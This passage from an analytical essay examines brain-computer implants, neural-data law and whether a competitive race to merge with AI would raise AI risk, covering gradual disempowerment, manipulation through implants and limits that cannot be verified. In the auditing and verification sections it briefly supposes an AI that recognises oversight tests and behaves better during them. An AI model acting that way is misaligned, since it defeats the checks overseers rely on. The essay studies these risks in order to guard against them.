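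An update could also change what a worker's device does after she has consented to it. A device that recorded whether she was concentrating might start nudging her back to work. Forlini reports that Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, expects two-way devices to make this possible, though Farahany doubts that the public would tolerate using brain surveillance to punish workers. The worker's consent before surgery doesn't show that she would accept a function that didn't exist at the time. She could in principle refuse the update, but not if the maker stopped supporting the old software.

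### What existing rules protect

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO calls the first global standard in the field. According to Smedley (2025), it warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or profile employees, and stresses explicit consent. Because consent means little unless people can refuse, this supports the claims handler. But the Recommendation is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy points out, so she could not sue her employer under it.

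Rules against using a device to coerce people also differ from rules against coercing people into having one. A draft of the Recommendation quoted by The Sociable would have ruled out using neurotechnology for undue influence or manipulation. An employer could still force people to wear a device that met that standard.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislation to give special protection to brain activity and information from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment against Emotiv, an American company that makes EEG headsets, and ordered it to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The reference to integrity could plausibly support someone who refused an implant, but the Emotiv case was about data and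 did not test this.

American states have mainly extended their privacy laws to neural data. Colorado and California classified it as sensitive information in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws on it in 2025. Colorado protects neural data only when it is used to identify someone, and its privacy act doesn't cover people in their role as employees. California's act covers employees, who can ask an employer to delete their neural data or limit its use. None of these laws gives anyone the right to refuse a headset and keep their job. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that privacy laws focus on who sees the data and do little to stop a device from nudging its user.

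Some states already have a more useful law, written for microchip implants. Wisconsin banned forced implantation in 2006, California did so in 2007, and several others followed. California's law covers implanted devices that can transmit personal information, and it forbids making a job or promotion conditional on having one. It would probably help a claims handler whose employer ordered a brain implant, if a court accepted that the device met the definition. It would not help the graduate, because the pressure on him comes from faster rivals rather than an employer's requirement.

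Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or school, with narrow exceptions for medicine and safety, according to *Closed-loop cognitive state control*. The ban applies even if workers agree, so no one needs the courage to refuse. But it covers only emotions, so a headset that measured tiredness for safety might be legal. The paper advises developers to determine where the boundary lies before they build anything.

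China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for BCI research in 2024. They put medical uses first, require informed consent, and allow some research on enhancement under strict supervision. They protect people who decline to join a study, but they are guidance for researchers, not rules for employers.

| Rule | Binding? | Privacy of brain data | Right to refuse a device |
|---|---|---|---|
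| UNESCO Recommendation | No | Yes | Supports it through consent, with no remedy in court |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Yes, and a court has enforced it | Possible, through mental and physical integrity |
| Colorado and California neural data laws | Yes | Yes, with limits | No |
| California ban on forced implants | Yes | No | Yes, if it covers brain implants; not headsets |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Yes | Partly | Only for systems that infer emotions |
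| China's research guidelines | No | Yes | In research only |

### Bans, caps and job protections

Protecting the jobs of people who refuse an implant can sometimes stop a race to adopt it without banning it. In the earlier model, a person adopts an implant if its own benefit b plus the competitive pressure p exceeds its cost c. Suppose b is 2, c is 4 and p is 5, with 4 of the 5 coming from an employer who would sack or demote anyone who refused. Then b plus p is 7, so everyone adopts and ends up 2 worse off. If the law removes the employer's threat, p falls to 1 and b plus p is only 3, so nobody adopts. Anyone for whom b is above 4 can still have the implant.

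The same law would do nothing for self-employed lawyers, whose pressure comes from clients, and little for the claims handlers with a quota of 55. Job protection is strongest when employers want a device for reasons other than speed, perhaps to monitor people, and weakest when the device makes workers faster.

A legal cap on working hours limits what people can gain from enhancement. *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors* describes a hypothetical transport company that makes its drivers take stimulants. The drivers can go further with fewer stops, and competitors must copy the policy or risk going out of business. American truck drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours before a long break, which removes most of the advantage of employing a driver who could manage 18. This protects drivers from the pressure to take stimulants, and it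 doesn't require drug tests.

Regulators can record a lawyer's hours, but they have no comparable way to limit how quickly the lawyer thinks. They could limit the device instead, for example by allowing healthy people read access but not write access. Such a limit might also prevent a wasteful race to upgrade. In the earlier example based on Sparrow's work, rivals gained 2 each from the first implant and then lost 2 each with every upgrade. Approving only the first model would preserve the gain, but regulators would have to recognize when to stop and might block a worthwhile upgrade.

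A ban on enhancement would protect even the graduate, since his rivals could not get implants either. It would also deny implants to people who would benefit from them regardless of what others did. Patients would need an exemption, and some healthy people would try to qualify for it, as some students may exaggerate symptoms to get ADHD drugs. Implants are easier to detect than most drugs used in sport, but a ban would not stop people abroad from getting them, and governments might hesitate to put their own workers at a disadvantage.

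A ban on employers requiring surgery has the strongest case for being passed now. It would place almost no burden on employers while no civilian job needs an implant, and legislators could use California's law as a model. A general ban on enhancement is harder to justify before anyone knows how large the benefits would be.

Governments could also make it easier to give up an implant by requiring makers to set aside money for support and removal before they sell any. If removal costs $30,000 and one maker in five fails during the life of its implants, a shared fund would need about $6,000 per device to cover these removals. This would add modestly to the price of brain surgery. The fund would not restore a user's lost skills or the job that depended on the implant.

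## Would a race to merge raise or lower the risk from AI?

A race to merge would probably raise the risk from AI. Buyers can see how much faster an implant makes them but can hardly tell how much control they have kept, so competition would favour designs that leave more decisions to the AI. Merging could still lower the risk for a while if people with implants kept doing work that firms and governments needed.

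### What a race selects for

Suppose two companies sell implants to lawyers. One device drafts a settlement offer and waits for the lawyer to approve it. The other sends the offer as soon as it detects that she has no strong objection. Lawyers with the second device settle more cases in a month. Their firms can count those cases, but not the offers the lawyers would have changed if they had thought for another minute. The faster device will sell better, and its competitor will have to copy it or lose customers.

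*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pressure on whole companies. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight will probably lose business to firms that don't. Workers with implants would face similar pressure to stop checking the AI's decisions. Outsiders would find this much harder to see than a company removing an approval step, because an employee could still approve each decision without thinking about it.

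A small model shows how far this could go. Let x be the share of a user's decisions that the device effectively makes by itself. Suppose that handing over decisions brings a benefit of 50x, and that the loss of control costs 80x², because people hand over trivial decisions first and important ones last. Buyers who notice only a fraction s of that cost will choose the x that maximizes

50x − s × 80x²

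The answer is x = 50 ÷ (160 × s), or 100% if that comes to more than 1.

| Share of the cost that buyers notice | Decisions left to the AI | Benefit as buyers see it | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Half | 63% | 15.6 | 0 |
| A quarter | 100% | 30 | −30 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The less buyers notice, the more control they hand over and the more satisfied they are with the device. High customer satisfaction would therefore be poor evidence that people had kept control.

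Better information would not be enough if buyers were also competing with each other. Suppose everyone notices the full cost, but a lawyer can also win clients by handing over a larger share of her decisions than her rival does, a gain worth 60 times the difference between their shares. Each lawyer then maximizes 110x − 80x², where x is the share she hands over, and hands over 69% of her decisions. Since both do the same, neither wins clients from the other, and each ends up 3.4 worse off than with no device.

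### When buyers would pay for control

The argument fails if somebody has to pay when control is lost. If a court can make a law firm pay for a ruinous settlement that no lawyer properly considered, the firm will want a device that waits for the lawyer and a record showing that it did. Liability works best when the harm is visible and easy to trace, and it works badly for catastrophes because the damage can exceed what the company is worth. A company worth $5 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage can lose only a twentieth of that amount.

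Certification could show buyers whether a user is in control. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) imagines auditing firms that directly check whether people have the qualities they claim, much as lenders now ask for bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their expensive clothes. An auditor of implants could secretly insert proposals that the user would certainly reject if they noticed them, and count how many get through. If the user caught about 300 in a row, the auditor could be 95% confident that the user misses fewer than 1% of such proposals, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

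Such tests would catch a device that ignores its user, but not one that had slowly changed what the user was willing to reject. A capable AI that recognized the tests could also behave better during them. Certificates would not reduce competitive pressure unless the law required them, because a lawyer might knowingly choose the faster, uncertified device.

Users might notice a loss of control and complain or switch brands. They would probably do so if an implant booked a flight they never wanted, but they are less likely to if it changed their values. Cvitkovic's *Cause Area* gives the example of a device that raises someone's earnings and subtly makes them less empathetic, and predicts that people will find such side effects hard to resist. The user's family might notice the change first, but the higher earnings would give the user a reason to keep the device.

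These protections would work best against everyday mistakes, which competition already gives firms some reason to fix. Rare disasters and slow changes in values matter more for the risk from AI, and buyers, courts and auditors would struggle to deal with them.

### Would people keep their influence?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if no AI system rebels. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Pay for human work has made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, which gives people money to spend and therefore influence over what companies produce. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, every government could end up in a similar position, and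 elections might continue but have less and less influence over what governments do.

The best reason to think that a race to merge would lower the risk from AI is that it would preserve human influence without relying on anyone's goodwill. If people with implants could compete with AI, they would still earn wages and pay taxes, and an army that needed them could not simply ignore their refusal to fire on a crowd.

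Merging works only while the human part adds something, and what it adds is likely to shrink as AI improves. *Cause Area* notes that people typically assume hybrid systems will lose to pure AI in the long run, but that hybrids might be useful early on, when small differences could shape what follows. On this view, merging would give people a few more years of bargaining power, which they could use to secure laws and property rights that would remain after that power was gone.

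Merging could also hide people's loss of influence. Suppose an insurer's AI can process 100 claims an hour alone and 102 when connected to a claims handler. The insurer still pays her a salary, so official statistics count her as a productive worker and show no fall in labour's share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, but a merged worker's output would be very hard to divide between her and the AI. They list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question.

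Two tests would help answer this question for a merged worker. One is to disconnect her and see how much output falls, which measures her bargaining power. The other is to see whether the system acts differently when she changes her mind, which measures her control. The claims handler nearly fails the first test, though she might pass the second if the insurer lets her overrule the AI. But the insurer loses little by taking that authority away, and it may gain speed. Under competition, merging could therefore slow the loss of human influence at first and later become part of that loss.

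As an alternative that needs no surgery, Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent a person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. An implant would add little to a faithful delegate, and it would give an unfaithful one a connection to the person's brain.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two scenarios of gradual decline, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Millions of people who had lost their jobs might vote to halt it or riot in front of data centres. Merging could weaken that resistance, because someone who still has a salary and experiences the AI's decisions as her own has little reason to protest.

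### Would spreading the power make it safer?

Musk wants billions of people to merge so that nobody can monopolize AI. Ball's *Humanity's Next Leap* adds that AI's powers will seem less extraordinary once everyone has them. It quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that equality lets all citizens hope for great things but leaves each of them weak. A person with a thousand expert AI workers could dominate a town where nobody else had any, but not a town where everyone had as many.

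This reasoning applies to domination better than to destruction. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them can end it. Science keeps giving more people more destructive power, and Persson and Savulescu expect that millions of people may eventually be able to cause a global catastrophe.

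The risk then depends heavily on how many people have such power. Suppose one person in a million would use it to kill as many people as possible. The chance that the group with this power includes such a person is 0.1% if the group has 1,000 people and 63% if it has a million. Other people with implants could help to stop an attack, but they would have to succeed every time.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that cognitive enhancement makes things worse in one respect if people don't also become more moral. They want researchers to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris accused them of wanting to pause cognitive enhancement, and argued that moral improvement must consist largely of better thinking. Persson and Savulescu replied that they want both kinds of enhancement, since finding a moral one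 will take a lot of science. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese use this point to argue against any delay, because holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back the search for moral enhancement.

The dispute matters for merging because people racing to merge would not wait for it to be settled. A lawyer would pay for an implant that helped her win cases, but one that made her fairer to the opposing side might make her lose them. Some improvements, such as better control of anger, would help with both fairness and winning. Where the two conflict, competition would lead lawyers to become cleverer before they became fairer.

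### Would merging slow down AI or speed it up?

If workers merged with AI were good enough, companies might need AI that works alone less. They could then invest less in fully autonomous systems, which could lower the chance of one escaping control. This would require merged workers and autonomous AI to be substitutes, so that companies would use one in place of the other.

Implants and AI seem to be complementary products. Healthy people would want an implant largely because of the AI it connected them to, so every sale would bring money to AI developers. Ball also suggests that closer fusion could give AI systems access to tacit knowledge, the skills that people use but can't put into words, and that lacking it may be one of the things holding AI back. For example, a surgeon with an implant might keep her job for several years because of her feel for tissue, while recordings from the implant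 taught the AI to operate without her.

Faster progress would leave less time for alignment. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. By that estimate, getting superintelligence five years sooner would raise the risk by about five points. These numbers are very rough, and McAleese points out that an aligned superintelligence could reduce other dangers, so delaying it also carries risk.

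Cognitive enhancement might reduce AI risk, according to McAleese, and implants would do so if they helped alignment researchers more than other developers. A race makes this harder because building a safe superintelligence requires solving alignment as well as building the system, so a team that skips alignment has less to do and may finish first. Implants that sped up every team would not remove that advantage.

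### Who would gain lasting power?

A two-year head start with an implant could matter for decades if the first users gained control of the companies, patents or laws that determine who gets the next one. For example, an early group of merged investors might buy the main manufacturer and keep its best model for themselves. The head start matters little if everyone else can later buy the same device. The risk also grows with the size of the advantage, so an implant that only sped up typing would not threaten equality.

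Implant manufacturers could become more powerful than their customers. A firm that can update millions of implants could learn what its users think of a proposed law, and with write access it might influence their opinions. Competition would limit this if users could change supplier, but it may also reduce the number of suppliers. Bostrom expects mental components built to a common standard to work together better and so be more productive, which creates pressure to standardize. Implants would face the same pressure if people used them to work together.

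Standardization makes it possible for one fault to mislead everyone at once, in which case nobody might be left to notice. Suppose any AI model for implants has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that misleads all its users. If 100 firms with independent models each serve 1% of users, about one firm's customers are misled in a typical year, and everyone else can help them. If everybody uses one model, the average number of victims is the same, but nothing happens in most years, and over 50 years there is about a 40% chance that everyone is misled at once.

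Rafferty argues that governments could use brain-computer interfaces to make dictatorship permanent. Dictators fall partly because they can't tell who secretly opposes them, and because crackdowns provoke more opposition. A regime with read access to people's brains could find dissidents before they had spoken to anyone. With write access, it could punish a disloyal thought as it occurred, or stimulate affection for the leader so that the thought never arose. Nuclear weapons would protect the regime from invasion.

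The rest of the world would be in danger because democracies would still sometimes collapse, as they do now, while dictatorships with implants would never become democracies. Suppose that in each decade 5% of democracies become dictatorships and 5% of dictatorships become democracies. The world then settles at half democracies and half dictatorships. If dictatorships then stopped becoming democracies, the democratic share would drop from 50% to 18% after 200 years and to 4% after 500.

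This outcome requires several things that may not happen. Nobody can yet write loyalty into a brain, and a regime would have to keep its engineers, generals and heirs from turning the system on one another. Some of the danger would exist without implants, since AI could strengthen dictators through cameras, phone records and robot police. But a race to merge would remove a large obstacle, because forcing brain surgery on a whole population would be extremely difficult. A new dictator might need only the manufacturer's passwords if citizens had already bought implants to keep their jobs.

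Rafferty considers some defences. Cyberattacks or an electromagnetic pulse might free people whose government controlled their implants, but a pulse destroys electronics over a wide area and would probably wreck hospitals and power supplies too. Companies could also satisfy consumers with good headsets that only read from the brain, but Rafferty warns that this might increase demand for implants.

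### What competition might leave behind

In the most extreme outcome of such a race, the world is rich but no one in it is conscious to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom describes how this could happen gradually in a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers". People upload their minds to computers, and mental abilities can then be separated and traded. Someone who needs arithmetic only once a month rents it. Others rent verbal skill, and eventually a service that reads their goals and makes their personal decisions. People who prefer to think for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. In the end, only specialized components may remain, none of them conscious.

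In a second scenario, the workers are still conscious but have lost everything they enjoy. Humour, friendship and play helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they might be a waste of time for a mind whose survival depended on output alone. Bostrom argues that past progress gives no assurance that competition will go on producing things worth having, though he doesn't claim that either future is likely.

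Merging would begin the outsourcing without uploading, since users would stop performing each function they handed to the AI. The process would be slower than with uploaded minds, which could copy themselves in moments and so spread a small advantage through the population very quickly. People with implants would still take decades to raise children, and those children would be born without implants. Competition among merged humans would mostly determine which devices and companies survived. As long as people were still able to hate a device, they could reject it.

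People who kept their hobbies might not die out, but they could become unimportant. Suppose they own half the world's wealth and their share grows by 2% a year, while everyone else's grows by 5%. After a century they are about seven times as rich but own only about 5% of the total. Bostrom would count this as a disaster too, because other agents would control nearly all the resources that could have supported lives worth living.

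Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. Governments could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidize the kinds of minds that people value. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and might eventually have to give up the policy. He therefore thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, an alliance of leading states or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. It could also be a dictatorship, and because a singleton is designed to have no rivals, nobody could remove it if it went wrong. Anyone who takes Rafferty's warning seriously should want strong limits on a singleton before giving it power over brains.

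### Are states already racing?

Rafferty notes that the American and Chinese governments both fund BCI research. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced six projects to build nonsurgical interfaces for able-bodied service members. It argued that AI, drones and cyberattacks could make future conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology. That reason would apply whatever China did. China's 2024 ethics guidelines also leave room for some enhancement research.

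The US government has also pointed to Chinese work as a threat. In December 2021 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, saying they supported the Chinese military with biotechnology, including "purported brain-control weaponry". Nita Farahany, a Duke law professor, told WBUR (2024) that China has called the human brain "the sixth domain of warfare" and is looking for ways to disable brains or spy on them. Her statement is an American's account of Chinese thinking, which is weaker evidence than a Chinese planning document would be, and it doesn't show that China funds BCIs in response to American ones.

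A race could start even if neither country had made much progress. Each government has to guess what the other's laboratories can do, and officials who overestimate the other side will spend more. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence to be at a disadvantage against states that give more power to AI. The pressure to choose performance over control would be especially strong in a military, where a drone operator who stops to reconsider may lose the drone. Commanders also have reasons to want control, since a weapon that ignores orders is dangerous to its owner, but they may care more about controlling the soldier than about whether the soldier controls the AI.

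### Could anyone verify a limit?

Inspectors could verify some limits on surgical implants. A scan shows whether a soldier has an implant, and if 5% of an army had one, scanning 60 soldiers at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes inspectors can choose from the whole army. A government that wanted to cheat would put its implants in a small secret unit and leave that unit off the list inspectors choose from.

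Checking what an implant does would be much harder. The same electrodes can often record and stimulate, so inspectors would need to examine the electronics to rule out stimulation. They would also need the software to learn how much control the device leaves to its user, and its owner could replace that software the next day. Armies would also be reluctant to show a rival how to interfere with their soldiers' brains. Headsets would be even harder to check because soldiers can take them off.

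Controls on supply would not help much either. Governments slow the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting enriched uranium, but BCIs need no comparably scarce material. Rafferty adds that a consumer product is harder to restrict than a military one, since any government can buy it and take it apart. The treaties banning landmines and chemical weapons suggest that states can build norms against a technology that is easy to make, though Rafferty thinks such norms could collapse in a crisis.

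A ban on implants in healthy soldiers would therefore be easier to verify than a rule that soldiers with implants must stay in control. The same is true of civilians. Governments could check who has an implant, and perhaps whether it can stimulate the brain, but to check how much its owner still decides, they would need tests that the AI might learn to pass. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI create a stronger incentive to evade them when they sacrifice more value, so people would have the most reason to evade the rule when implants had become most useful.
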